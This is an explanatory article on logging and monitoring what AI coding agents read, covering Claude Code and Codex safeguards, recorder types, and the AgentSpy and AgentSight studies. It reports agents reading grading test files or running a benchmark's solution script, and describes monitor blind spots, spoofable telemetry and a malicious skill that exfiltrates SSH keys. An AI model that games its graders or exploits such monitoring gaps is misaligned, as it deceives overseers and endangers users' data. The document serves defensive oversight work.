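# Monitoring what an AI agent reads, not only what it changes

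## Why an agent's reading is watched less than its writing

An AI agent is a language model that works toward a goal by calling tools in a loop. The model only produces text. A program around it, called the harness, runs each tool call the model writes and returns the result as more text, which the model uses to write its next call. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the model runs in the cloud, while the harness runs on the developer's laptop and carries out the model's requests to run tests, open a file or create a branch (Wiesen, *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*). Whatever a tool returns enters the context window, which is the text currently available to the model, and can affect everything the model does afterwards. The trajectory is the harness's record of a session, including the reasoning, tool calls and results.

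Sorting an agent's tool calls into reads and writes helps with oversight. A read brings information to the agent, as when it opens a file, lists a folder, runs a search, queries a database or fetches a page. A write changes something or sends something out, such as an edit, a deployment or an email. Safeguards on current agents mostly apply to writes.

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a test that fails in leap years. A plausible session looks like this:

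| Step | What the agent does | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lists the project folder | Read |
| 2 | Searches the code for the failing function | Read |
| 3 | Opens the file that contains it | Read |
| 4 | Fetches the date library's documentation from the web | Read, though the request also goes out |
| 5 | Edits two lines | Write |
| 6 | Runs the tests | Write, since tests execute code and can leave files behind; the agent then reads the output |
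| 7 | Commits the change | Write |

Actions labeled as reading can also send information out. Fetching a page sends an address to somebody else's server, and a search query shows the search company what the agent is working on. Data can also be put in an address deliberately. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that when the company tested the safeguards of its coding agent, Claude Code, its simulated data thefts included credentials embedded in web addresses.

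An agent can break into a system without changing anything, for example by finding a colleague's access token and using it to open a database. Anthropic's current documentation for Claude Code lists some reads of this kind among the actions blocked by default. The list covers requests for credentials from a cloud machine's metadata service, an internal address that hands out the machine's own keys, and reads of credentials that belong to the host computer rather than to the task.

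### Five kinds of sensitive read

Most reads are as dull as steps 1 to 3. A monitor has more reason to look at these:

- Credentials, meaning passwords, API keys, tokens and private keys. An agent that opens one its task does not call for may be about to use access that nobody gave it.
- Answer keys and grading files, such as hidden tests or scoring scripts. Opening them can mean that the agent is working toward the marking scheme and has stopped working on the problem.
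- Oversight files: logs, monitor settings, the agent's own permission rules, notes on how people supervise it. Interest in these could signal that the agent is learning what its overseers are able to detect.
- Other people's data, for example mail, customer records or a colleague's folder. Such a read may show that the agent has strayed from its task, and it can breach someone's privacy whatever the agent does next.
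- Unsanctioned messages from other agents, left in a place that nobody set up for the purpose. They could signal that agents are coordinating out of their operators' sight, or that one is steering another.

None of these proves misconduct. An agent repairing a login page has good reason to look at the project's keys. Claude Code's defaults allow the agent to read a `.env` file, where such keys are usually stored, and to send a credential to the service it belongs to.

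### How Claude Code and Codex treat reads

In Claude Code's manual mode, the user approves most edits, shell commands and network requests. In auto mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews actions in the user's place. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on several subscription plans would start in auto mode from August 14. Since version 2.1.283, auto mode has been the built-in default on every plan for interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor.

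Anthropic built auto mode in three tiers. Tools that cannot change state, such as file reads, text search and code navigation, run without review. A user's standing permissions mostly apply at this tier too. Edits inside the project folder also run without review, because the user can inspect them later through version control. A classifier reviews everything else: shell commands, web fetches, calls to outside services, the launching of helper agents, and file operations outside the project.

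So in the leap-year session, the classifier by default receives the documentation fetch, the test run and the commit. It is not sent the folder listing, the search, the opened file or the edit. The edit will still appear in the diff that the developer reviews before merging, but a diff doesn't show which files the agent opened.

The classifier also judges other actions without a record of what the agent has read. In the requests that Claude Code itself sends, Anthropic gives the classifier the user's messages, the project's instruction file and the agent's tool calls, but leaves out read-only lookups and the results of every tool. If an agent opens a salary spreadsheet and then runs an ordinary-looking script, the classifier assesses the script with no record that the agent opened the spreadsheet. Anthropic has a decent reason for leaving this out, since text in a file or web page can contain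 a prompt injection, meaning hidden instructions that redirect an agent from its user's task, and these cannot affect a classifier that never receives the text. Including the agent's own messages and the tool results also made the classifier worse at catching real overreach. Anthropic concedes that the classifier therefore cannot trace where the agent's information came from. If the agent acts on a job number that the user never mentioned, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent got the number from a query or made it up.

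A separate probe scans file contents, web pages and command output before they reach the model, and adds a warning to the context when it finds what looks like a prompt injection. This helps protect the agent from the material, but the probe doesn't check whether the agent should have sought the material out. If an agent opens an answer key on its own initiative, the probe won't flag it, because an answer key contains no prompt injection.

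Reads outside the project get somewhat more oversight. According to Anthropic's tool reference, the built-in read and search tools in manual mode prompt the user for paths outside the working directory. In auto mode, the user gets a prompt at the first such read. One of the four possible answers permits all later reads outside the project and stops the prompt, and another blocks them in every later session. Background sessions and non-interactive runs, which have no user present, show no prompt, and the reads go ahead unless someone has already set the block.

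Claude Code's rule for session transcripts, the local history files of the agent's current and earlier sessions, is a smaller example of the same priorities. The rule blocks the agent from writing to transcripts, which protects the record from tampering. It does not block reading them, even though transcripts are used for oversight and may hold secrets from earlier work.

Operators can monitor and restrict what an agent reads, but they have to set this up themselves. Anthropic lets developers attach a hook to Claude Code, a small program that runs before each tool call, including calls that would be approved automatically, and can inspect or refuse a read. Developers can also write deny rules that block particular paths. The University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* warns staff that the product comes with no file restrictions configured, and that the most common mistake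 is to assume that the built-in sandbox restricts everything Claude reads.

OpenAI's Codex also restricts writing more than reading, mainly through a sandbox, a set of limits that the operating system enforces on every command. By default, Codex may read files almost anywhere, but it may write only in the workspace and may not use the network. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (Vaughan, 2026) still listed the default mode as "Read anywhere" at the end of August. The first prototype of the Windows version used a type of access token that triggers an extra permission check for writes but not for reads. A later design ran commands under a separate Windows account that could not open the developer's profile folder. To keep the agent's reading broad, Wiesen's team added a setup step that gave the account read access to that folder and to the main system and program folders.

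Codex also has an automatic reviewer, Auto-review, which an operator can use in place of the user. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, it evaluates only actions that already need approval, such as requests to leave the sandbox, and anything inside the sandbox continues without an extra check. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that a model that hides its intentions may act within the sandbox in ways the reviewer never sees, and they call for other kinds of monitoring to cover that.

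Like Claude Code, Codex has tighter settings available. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a beta feature that lets an operator deny reads of chosen files, such as every `.env` file or the folder that holds a user's SSH keys. Codex can also export a log of tool decisions and results to an organisation's own monitoring system, though the export is off by default. The cloud version of Codex makes configured secrets available during setup and removes them before the agent starts work, so there are no agent reads of those secrets to monitor.

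### The case for leaving reads alone, and the reply

The most obvious reason is volume. Before Codex had a Windows sandbox, its users there could either approve nearly every command, including reads, or switch approvals off entirely. Wiesen calls the first option "inefficient and pesky". In the leap-year example, it meant four prompts before any code changed. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and ran without review. Auto-review examined the other 720 and refused 7. The snapshot does not separate reads from sandboxed edits and commands, but sending every read to a reviewer would clearly add a great deal of work. In Claude Code, each classifier check also sends part of the transcript to a model and waits for the answer, so reviewing every file the agent opens would slow the agent down.

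Another reason is approval fatigue, the habit of clicking "yes" without looking. Anthropic's engineers first reported that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and the company later put the figure at 97%. A high rate could mean that most requests are harmless, so Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, it replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command, while Claude Code's auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Refusals fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers may have been careless because they were in a practice environment rather than working on code they cared about. But these caveats don't easily explain the decline over a session, which suggests that prompts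 for harmless reads would use up attention that users need for the rare dangerous write.

Finally, reads look reversible. Opening a file leaves it unchanged, whereas a force-push or a dropped database table may destroy work permanently. Anthropic aims its classifier at actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment.

I think most security people would call this last argument the weak one, because reading a file can expose its contents even though it leaves the file intact. Version control can restore a deleted function in seconds, but no command can remove a password from the model's context, from the trajectory on disk and from the servers that processed the session. The owner therefore has to change the password, which isn't an option when the exposed file is a medical record.

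A defender of the current design can argue that a secret in a context window harms nobody until it gets out, so it is enough to guard the exits. This is a strong argument for credentials and personal data, and both companies put effort there, but the guards don't catch everything. In the first published tests of auto mode, the full classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 simulated data thefts and 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. Later work with the safety company Apollo Research reduced the miss rate on a different set of deliberate attacks from 12% to 7%.

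Monitoring only what an agent sends out also misses some sensitive reads. An agent that has read the answer key submits a good-looking solution, as its user asked, and sends out nothing forbidden. An agent that has learned what its monitor fails to detect reveals this only by behaving in ways the monitor does not flag. In both cases the write looks ordinary, and the earlier read may be the only sign that anything is wrong.

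The volume of reads, the delay and reviewer fatigue all count against stopping an agent at each read, but much less against logging each one, since logging interrupts nobody and people can review the reads later. Security teams adopted this compromise long ago.

### Reading as evidence before AI agents

*Computer Security Threat Monitoring and Surveillance* (James P. Anderson Co., 1980) is an early study that treats unauthorized reading as a threat on a level with tampering. Its definition of a threat covers deliberate unauthorized attempts to access information, as well as attempts to manipulate it or to disable a system. The company prepared the study for a customer that wanted more from its audit trails, the records its mainframes kept of who had used what.

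The study distinguishes the masquerader, who works under somebody else's name and password, from the legitimate user who misuses their own permissions. The masquerader should show up as extra activity, such as use at odd hours, an abnormal volume of data, or unfamiliar patterns of file access. Legitimate users are harder to catch because access controls permit what they are doing. The company argued that the audit trail would be virtually the only means of detecting use that is "authorized but excessive".

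The study's method was simple enough to run on the machines of the time. The program treats each job or session as a unit and records measures such as connection time, characters of input and output, and number of file references. It groups sessions that use an identical set of files, on the theory that they should be similar, and keeps a running mean and standard deviation for each group. If any measure is more than 2.58 standard deviations from the group's mean, the program lists the session in an exception report for the security officer. (The study describes this as the outer five percent, but for normally distributed values it is closer to one percent.) The program also reports any combination of files it has not recorded before as a new event, regardless of the session's measurements.

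James P. Anderson Co. acknowledged limits to detecting misuse from audit records. Someone who extracts two extra records from a file they are allowed to use will never stand out statistically. A user who gains control of the operating system can work below the level at which the machine keeps its records, and so leaves none. The records came from accounting systems built for billing, some of which reported only how many pages of data had moved, not whether the user had read or written them.

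Dorothy Denning's 1987 paper *An Intrusion-Detection Model* turned the approach into a general scheme. A system builds statistical profiles of how users normally treat files, programs and other objects, then flags activity that departs from them. The profiles cover file reads as well as writes. This tradition suits AI agents fairly well because an agent resembles the legitimate user of 1980. The harness gives it real permissions, and any misuse happens within them.

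An intrusion in 2023 showed how useful a log of reads can be. In May and June, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, which investigators associate with the Chinese state, broke into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people on Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by a US government panel called the Cyber Safety Review Board, describes how the intruders had obtained a Microsoft signing key from 2016. They used it to forge the tokens by which the mail system recognises its users, so the system treated them as valid users. Their aim was to read email, and they downloaded about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone.

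The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. Its security staff had written a custom rule, called Big Yellow Taxi, that analysed the MailItemsAccessed log, which tracks access to mailboxes. On June 16, a day after the staff first saw anomalies, the rule produced several alerts. The staff graded the event as moderate because the activity could have looked normal and the rule had raised false alarms before, but they investigated and called Microsoft the same day. Microsoft confirmed the intrusion over the following ten days and found 21 more victim organisations in its wider investigation.

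The log exposed intruders who had passed every identity check, through a rule that often raised false alarms and was not obviously right when it fired. The log did not prevent the intrusion, and the intruders had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks. They may have gained access before May 15, the start date Microsoft published, because standard practice was to keep logs for 30 days.

The State Department could query MailItemsAccessed only because it had bought a premium licence; a customer on a cheaper plan could not have written the rule. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that cloud providers include a minimum standard of audit logging by default, at no extra charge. Microsoft had already said in July 2023 that it would offer the enhanced logging free, after lawmakers rebuked it for charging extra, according to CIO Dive.

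Cloud storage has a similar gap. Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure have long recorded administrative changes automatically but left customers to turn on the logs that show who read which object. Anyone who gives an agent access to such a store should check that setting before the first session, because logs turned on later will not include earlier reads.

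## Recording what an agent reads

An operator can record reads in other places besides a storage service's access log. A request for a file goes over the network from the model to the harness, then to the operating system, and the contents come back the same way. They can put a recorder at any of these points, but each one misses reads that another would record.

Most operators already have the agent's trajectory, whose smallest unit is the tool call. That is enough when the agent reads files with the harness's own read tool. But if the agent runs a script that opens forty files, the trajectory contains only the command and whatever the script printed.

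### Hooks in the harness

The code editor Cursor has a built-in agent and, like Claude Code, supports hooks. Its `beforeReadFile` hook runs a program of the operator's choice each time the agent is about to read a file. Elastic's *13 million tool calls* describes a 280-line script that the software company runs from this and a dozen other Cursor hooks on its employees' machines. The script records the time, user, machine, model, session, tool, command and file path, but not file contents or prompts. In the first two months, it logged more than 13 million events from over 1,100 machines, or roughly 200 per machine per day. File reads outnumbered shell commands by about four to one, which nobody at the company had expected.

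Cursor's file-read hook does not run for every read. In *beforeFileRead hook not invoked if file is open*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a user of a May 2026 version reported that the hook did not run when the file was already open in the editor. Cursor's support reproduced the fault, which occurred because the agent took the text from the editor's memory, bypassing the layer where the hook runs. Cursor's *Hooks* lists a separate hook for Tab, the editor's autocomplete feature, so an operator who registers only the agent's hook gets no record of what Tab reads. If the agent reads a file through a shell command, the shell hook records the text of the command, which may not contain the file's path.

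Hooks use little compute, but the agent has to wait for each one to respond. Elastic's script therefore approves the read before writing anything to disk, so that a logging fault can't hold up a developer. If the hook crashes, Cursor by default lets the read go ahead unrecorded. The `failClosed` option blocks the read instead, so the agent can't read anything until the hook works again.

An agent could alter this log fairly easily. On macOS, the developer's account owns the log file until Elastic's collector ships it, and the agent normally runs under that same account. Cursor's sample audit script writes to a file in `/tmp`, which is no better protected. Elastic partly addresses this by treating it as a signal when a machine stays active but its events stop.

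### OpenTelemetry

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for programs to report their activity to a collector. Claude Code supports it, but the export is off by default. According to Anthropic's monitoring reference, the basic record of a file read contains the tool's name, the duration and the sizes of the input and result, but not the path, so turning on the export does not by itself produce a usable read log. An operator also has to set `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS` to record the tool's arguments, and values over 512 characters are truncated.

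Another setting, `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_CONTENT`, lets the optional tracing feature record what the tool returned. Claude Code writes no such output record when the agent reads an image or a PDF, or rereads a file that hasn't changed, so counting outputs will undercount reads. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* also makes tool arguments, tool results, search queries and retrieved documents opt-in, because they may be sensitive. The conventions still have "Development" status, so field names could change.

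A harness also does things it doesn't report. *Mind the Gap* (Holmwood, 2026) compared Claude Code's telemetry on Windows with the operating system's log of process starts. In one run, Claude Code started 26 processes without a tool call, including git commands and queries to the Windows registry. None of them appeared in the telemetry.

The export uses few resources, but its records are easily lost. Anthropic acknowledges that if the collector is unreachable, Claude Code keeps working and drops the records without raising an error. The records are also only as trustworthy as the process that emits them. Holmwood showed that someone who controlled the machine could make the telemetry show a different file from the one the agent had touched. A less serious weakness is that a project's settings file can switch the export off, and agents routinely edit project files. An administrator can prevent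 this by configuring the exporter in the organisation's managed settings.

### Gateways and network logs

Many agents reach databases, ticket systems and other outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to models. A gateway, which is a proxy that these calls pass through, can log the tool's name, the full query and the full result on a machine where the agent has no account. It cannot log local file reads or calls that take another route.

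Calls often bypass the gateway. Levine, Lejeail and Mooney report in *What we learned about AI agent security by monitoring our agents* that some applications at Datadog, a monitoring company, contacted model providers directly. An inventory built from gateway traffic would have missed them. Elastic found its staff using more than 300 distinct MCP servers, 86% of which had only one or two users. A central team is unlikely to have put all of those behind a gateway.

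Even for the calls it handles, a gateway records what the tool reported, which may be wrong. Holmwood built an MCP tool that only returned a success message, and both the network log and the harness's telemetry recorded a success. Gateways also need upkeep because client protocols change often and some programs will not connect through a proxy.

An operator can instead place the gateway between the harness and the model. The harness must send everything the model reads through this point, so the gateway's log is a nearly direct record of the context window. The log also contains every secret the agent has seen, which makes storing it a risk. It doesn't include anything that a script reads but doesn't pass back to the model.

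A plain network log is a lighter option that shows which hosts the agent's machine contacted, when, and how much data moved. The log usually doesn't show which page or record the agent fetched, because most traffic is encrypted. It also doesn't include local reads.

### The data service's own log

A database or document store can record the exact rows or files someone requested, and the agent cannot edit a log on another company's server. The operator may have to pay for this logging or switch it on, as with the State Department's licence and the cloud storage defaults.

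The main weakness of a service's log for monitoring agents is that it may not identify who made a request. Levine and colleagues point out that the log may show that an engineer's token opened customer data, but not whether the engineer or an agent used the token. Giving each agent its own identity solves most of this problem. Where that isn't possible, the operator has to match the service's log against the harness's log by timestamp, which becomes unreliable when an engineer and an agent work at the same time.

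A service's log can also be incomplete. *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You*, by the security company Pistachio, describes the company's discovery in July 2025 that Microsoft 365 Copilot sometimes opened a file and returned its contents without leaving an entry in the audit log. Microsoft rated the flaw "important", fixed it on August 17 and chose not to notify customers, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218*. Anyone who relied on the log for the months before the fix could not tell from the log itself that entries were missing.

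### The operating system

To read a file, a program must make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Recording these calls captures the read whether the agent used a tool, a shell command or a script. On Linux, the audit service auditd logs each system call that matches the operator's rules. eBPF, a kernel feature, lets an operator load small, pre-checked programs that observe events as they happen. Falco, a security monitor, can use eBPF to collect system calls, and it applies rules to them and raises alerts.

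These logs record the path, process, account and outcome, but not the tool call or task involved. A fetched web page or a database query appears only as a connection. An agent without administrator rights cannot normally alter the logs or stop the recorder, which is a good reason never to grant it those rights on a machine you want to monitor.

Host-level recording produces many events. Holmwood recorded around 900 process events per run for sessions in which the agent made a single tool call. That count excludes file reads, which generate far more events on Windows. File-read events also identify a file by an internal reference, which has to be translated into a name using a further stream of events. Even without file reads, one of these sessions produced more than four times as many events as Elastic's hooks logged per machine in a day. Most of the volume comes from recording the whole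 machine, so an operator can reduce it by running the agent under its own account and recording only that account and the processes it starts.

### AgentSpy

In *AgentSpy*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) describe a system of this sort and measure how much it adds to ordinary testing. AgentSpy runs an agent in a fresh virtual machine. It starts recording after setup and stops before collecting the results, so neither step counts as the agent's behaviour. In the reliability part of the study, auditd logged the system calls of the agent and every process it started, and the network monitor Zeek logged the traffic and supplied host names. AgentSpy ignores very frequent calls that name no resource, such as reading more bytes from an already open file, so the log shows how often a process opened a file but not how much of it the process read.

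Their main example is a task in which the agent has to find fabricated entries in a bibliography. The task comes with a skill, a folder of instructions and scripts that a developer supplies to the agent. In the malicious version, one extra instruction asks the agent to run a script called `sync_cache.sh` before it reports. The script uploads the user's private SSH keys to an outside server, then runs the check that the task really calls for, so the result looks normal. This is what each recorder would hold:

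| Recorder | What it holds |
|---|---|
| Trajectory | One command, `sync_cache.sh`, which exited successfully |
| `beforeReadFile` hook | Nothing, because the agent never used the read tool |
| Shell hook, OpenTelemetry | The same command, marked as successful |
| Gateway for MCP tools | Nothing |
| Network log | A connection to `drop.example.net` |
| System calls | The script starts; the program `curl` opens `/home/ubuntu/.ssh/id_rsa`; `curl` connects to `drop.example.net` |

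Bühler and colleagues report the trajectory and the system calls; the other rows follow from each recorder's position. An investigator with only the network log would know that data had been sent out, but not that it was a private key. AgentSpy raises two alerts here, one for opening the key and one for contacting a host that isn't on the task's list.

To compare runs, AgentSpy turns each one into a star graph. The central node stands for the whole run, and each outer node is a command, a file or a host. Each edge is labeled with an action, such as "reads", and how many times it happened. File names, unlike process numbers, stay the same from run to run, so two star graphs are easy to compare.

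The comparison works on proportions. Within each type of resource, AgentSpy divides each count by the total, which gives the share *p(r)* of resource *r*. The similarity of runs *a* and *b* for resource type *T* is then:

`sim_T(a, b) = Σ min(p_a(r), p_b(r)) / Σ max(p_a(r), p_b(r))`

The sums run over all resources of that type in either run. The result is 1 if both runs used the same resources in the same proportions and 0 if they had none in common. AgentSpy averages this result over the three types and, for a set of runs, over all pairs of runs.

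Suppose run *a* opens the bibliography three times and the instructions once, giving shares of 0.75 and 0.25. Run *b* does the same but also opens a grading file once, so its shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Adding the smaller share for each file gives 0.8 and adding the larger gives 1.2, so the file similarity is 0.8/1.2, or 0.67. If each run had opened the ordinary files 99 times in total, the one extra read would have lowered the similarity only to 0.98. A reviewer can use a low score to choose which run to look at, but the agent may still have read the grading file in a run with a high score. If it reads that file in every run, the scores won't differ at all.

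Bühler and colleagues ran 77 tasks from the SkillsBench benchmark three times each, with Codex as the harness and three models: gpt-5.6-terra, deepseek-v4-flash and glm-5.3-flash. They compared sets of three runs of the same task with mixed sets, in which one or two runs came from another task. The runs in the unmixed set were more similar to each other in 92.2% of the comparisons. With gpt-5.6-terra, the average similarity was 0.60 for unmixed sets and 0.30 for mixed ones.

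This test was fairly easy because the other task was always the one whose instructions differed most. It shows that the graph reflects what a task involves, but not that it can be used to pick out a bad run of the same task. File accesses alone separated the sets about as widely, on average, as all three types together, but they failed on 12 tasks rather than 4. On 46 of the 77 tasks, no run with gpt-5.6-terra contacted any host except the model's provider, so a network log would have contained nothing about what the agent read.

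AgentSpy reports showed activity unrelated to the task even in some runs that passed every test. In 88 combinations of task and model, all three runs passed every test. Two authors independently reviewed the reports for these combinations and disagreed on only two. They found unrelated activity in 16 of the 88 (18%), counting a combination if any of its three runs showed it.

"Unrelated" covers a wide range of behavior. Eight cases involved network access that nobody had asked for. In one of these, an agent on the bibliography task tried DuckDuckGo after Crossref, a database of publications, returned only fuzzy matches, which many users would consider diligent. In five cases, the agent explored the machine outside its workspace.

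In six cases, or 7%, the agent read the test files used to grade it. All six were among the 27 combinations that used deepseek-v4-flash. In one, a financial report task, the agent read the tests before it wrote its answer. The test results alone could not have shown that the agent read these files, though the reads don't establish its purpose.

The record also showed which files the agent did not open. In 15 combinations, at least one run reached the right answer even though the agent had not opened some or all of the guidance the developers supplied. In two of those combinations, the agent had run the benchmark's own solution script.

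For security, AgentSpy uses Falco with fixed rules that cover reads of credentials, changes outside the workspace, untrusted programs or gains in privilege, and connections to unlisted hosts. Bühler and colleagues took one attack from each of five categories in Skill-Inject, a benchmark of malicious skills. Using gpt-5.1-codex-max, they ran each attack five times with the malicious instruction and five times without it, for a total of 50 runs.

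The agent carried out the attack in 18 of the 25 runs that contained one. AgentSpy caught 14 of the 18, including every case of data theft, destruction, denial of service and malware. It raised no false alarm in the 32 runs where nothing bad happened.

All four misses were backdoors. In these runs, the script added a malicious remote, an outside address to which git can send code, to the project's git settings. The rules allowed this change because it was inside the workspace, and the agent never sent anything to the address, so there was no network connection to detect. AgentSpy would have raised an alert only at the first upload to that address. A rule against new remotes would catch the backdoor sooner, but adding a remote is a normal step in many tasks. The study tested only one attack per category, so it is better evidence of how such rules fail than of how often they do.

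**Overhead.** Bühler and colleagues timed 12 tasks, each ten times with monitoring and ten times without, and found no significant slowdown. But agents vary so much from run to run that ten repetitions can reveal only large effects. In 8 of the 12 comparisons, the monitored runs had the lower median time, which monitoring cannot have caused. In another, the median was 141 seconds with Falco and 107 without, yet the difference was not statistically significant.

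### Linking a file access to the message behind it

AgentSpy lists everything that happened in a run, but it doesn't connect a given file access to the step that caused it. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, try to make that link. AgentSight uses eBPF twice: to copy the model's messages at the point where the agent's software encrypts or decrypts them, and to record system calls. It then matches the two streams using three clues:

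- whether the process descends from the agent
- whether the call came within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a model response
- whether a file name, address or command in the response also appears in the call

A second language model reads the combined trace and judges whether it looks suspicious.

In one trial, a prompt injection in a web page led a coding agent to read the machine's `/etc/passwd` file and send it to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events, merged them into 37, and gave a second model a trace that ran from the page fetch to the upload. That model rated the trace as an attack with high confidence. Across three developer tasks with Claude Code, monitoring added an average of 2.9% to the running time, but this figure is rough because each task ran only three times per condition.

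The matching fails when cause and effect are far apart. If an agent schedules a job and the system runs it an hour later, the process doesn't descend from the agent and the time window has closed. In *AgentLoupe*, Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) attach an identifier to each file the agent writes, and any process that later opens the file inherits the link. This increased running time by 4.5% to 8%, compared with 1.7% to 4.5% for AgentSight on the same machine. Bao and colleagues demonstrated the method on two attacks but have not yet measured how often the identifiers spread too far or get lost.

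AgentSpy's simpler record is enough to find out whether an agent opened a private key, but AgentSight is more useful for finding out what prompted the agent to open it.

### Where to store the log

Wherever the recorder runs, it should send the log off the agent's machine quickly. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most agents keep a simple log file that a malicious skill or tool can overwrite. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) describes a safer setup in which the agent's environment can send events to a separate store but cannot read or change existing entries. Blocking reads matters too, because an agent that can read the log can find out what is being recorded.

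*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds hash chaining, where each entry includes a fingerprint of the one before it, so that deleting or editing an entry breaks the chain. The survey also notes that the US National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence has asked for logs that can resist tampering by agents. These measures don't help if an event never reaches the store.

### A minimal read log

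No single recorder fills in every field that an investigator needs. A reasonable minimum, with one row per read, looks like this:

| Field | Content | Usual source |
|---|---|---|
| `time`, `sequence` | Time in UTC, and a counter to order events that share a timestamp | Any recorder |
| `host`, `account` | Machine and user account | Operating system or hook |
| `started_by`, `agent` | Who began the session, and the agent's own identity | Whatever launched the agent |
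| `session_id`, `task_id` | The session, and the ticket or job it serves | Harness; the launcher adds the task |
| `call_id` | The tool call that led to the read | Harness |
| `process` | Process number, parent process and program | Operating system |
| `action` | Open, list, search, query or fetch | Any recorder |
| `resource` | The full path, address or table | Operating system or data service |
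| `outcome`, `size` | Succeeded, failed or refused; bytes or rows returned | Operating system, harness or data service |
| `recorder` | Which recorder made the entry, and its version | Any recorder |

*Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) gives a similar sample entry for an agent reading a project file. The entry links the read to a session, a step in the agent's plan, a tool call and the permission that allowed it, so an investigator can find which calls used a given permission after the plan changed. The entry stores hashes of the parameters and output instead of the raw text. The log's retention policy determines whether the contents are kept at all.

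The task is the field most often missing, because none of the recorders has information about what the agent is supposed to be doing. In Claude Code, the launcher can supply it through `OTEL_RESOURCE_ATTRIBUTES`, which adds custom labels to every event. Without a record of the task, nobody can later tell whether a read was necessary.

The record should name the resource the agent actually reached. Holmwood found that the harness logged a command containing a variable, while the process log showed the value Windows had filled in. The record should also include refused reads, since a blocked attempt to open a key may matter more than a hundred successful reads of source code.

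`call_id` is hard to fill in at the operating-system level, and Holmwood had to put a marker in the text of each command to match the logs. When Claude Code's tracing feature is on, each shell command inherits an environment variable, `TRACEPARENT`, that identifies the tool call. A host-level recorder could capture this variable and use it instead of a marker to join the two logs.

Elastic's first version stored each event as the hook delivered it, with the useful fields nested three levels deep and in different places for different events. Queries were very hard to write until the team moved the tool, command and path to the top level. The team also kept the original event as a backup.

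### Testing the coverage

Recorders can fail without anyone noticing. When Elastic rolled out its hooks, the deployment software reported success on every machine, but no events arrived because Cursor had not restarted. Elastic also found that Cursor never ran a script whose path contained a space. The only way to know what a log covers is to make some test reads and check whether they appear in it.

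Create about twenty files and records, each with a unique name and a unique string inside, and have an agent read every one by a set route. Models don't always follow such instructions exactly, so ask the agent to return each string as proof that the read took place. Then search the log for each name. Coverage is the number of reads in the log divided by the number that took place. The routes should include those where recorders are known to fail:

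| Known read | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Read tool, file closed | The baseline |
| Read tool, file open in the editor | The fault in Cursor's hook |
| A PDF, and a second read of an unchanged file | Claude Code's missing output records |
| A shell command that names the file | Whether the path reaches the `resource` field |
| A script that opens the file | Whether the log sees below the tool call |
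| A helper agent that opens the file | Whether the read carries the right session |
| A web page and a database query | Whether the log goes beyond local files |
| A file that the agent may not open | Whether the log keeps refusals (there is no string to return, so check the error message) |

Results should be reported separately for each route. If the log contains 17 of 20 reads, coverage is 85%, but if the three missing reads are the only ones made by scripts, the log misses that entire route, which is the one the stolen SSH key took. Repeating the same read a hundred times adds little because these gaps are systematic.

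Counting how many entries carry the correct session, task and tool call is also useful, since a read that nobody can attribute is of limited use. Two further checks take a few minutes: disconnecting the collector mid-session to see whether anyone gets an alert, and trying to edit an old log entry from the agent's own account, which should fail. The whole test needs repeating after every update to the harness, because vendors often change their hooks and event formats.

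## Keeping read logs without creating a new leak

A read log that passes those tests can still cause a leak. If it holds the full text of everything an agent opened, it also holds every password, salary and diagnosis the agent came across. The systems that held this information had separate access controls, and anyone who steals the log bypasses them all. The operator therefore has to decide how much of each read to keep.

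### From names to full text

The lightest option is to record only each item's name (its path, address or table), along with the time, the session and the other log fields. Elastic's Cursor script works this way. Names are enough to find every session that opened a given file, but not to tell what the file contained at the time. Names can also reveal sensitive information, as with a file called `redundancies_march.xlsx` or a search query containing a patient's name.

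Adding a hash of the content to the log helps an investigator determine what a file contained. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any input into a short string of fixed length. The same input always gives the same string, and the process can't be reversed. If a web page with hidden instructions turns up in one session, the operator can hash a saved copy and search for other sessions that read the identical page. Only exact copies match, so a page that prints today's date will have a different hash tomorrow. The operator also needs a copy of the content to compare. For code in a git repository, the path and commit ID are enough to recover the committed text, so the log needs more information only for uncommitted edits.

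An attacker can recover a short secret from its hash by hashing every possible value until one matches. A six-digit PIN has a million possible values and a nine-digit US social security number has at most a billion. One modern graphics card computes billions of SHA-256 hashes per second, so either search takes about a second or less. A random 128-bit API key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so a full search at ten billion guesses per second would take around 10²¹ years.

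Longer documents aren't always safe either. Suppose an agent opens a standard pay letter in which only the name and salary vary. A colleague who knows the template and the name can hash the letter with every whole-pound salary from £20,000 to £200,000. A laptop can make all 180,001 attempts almost instantly.

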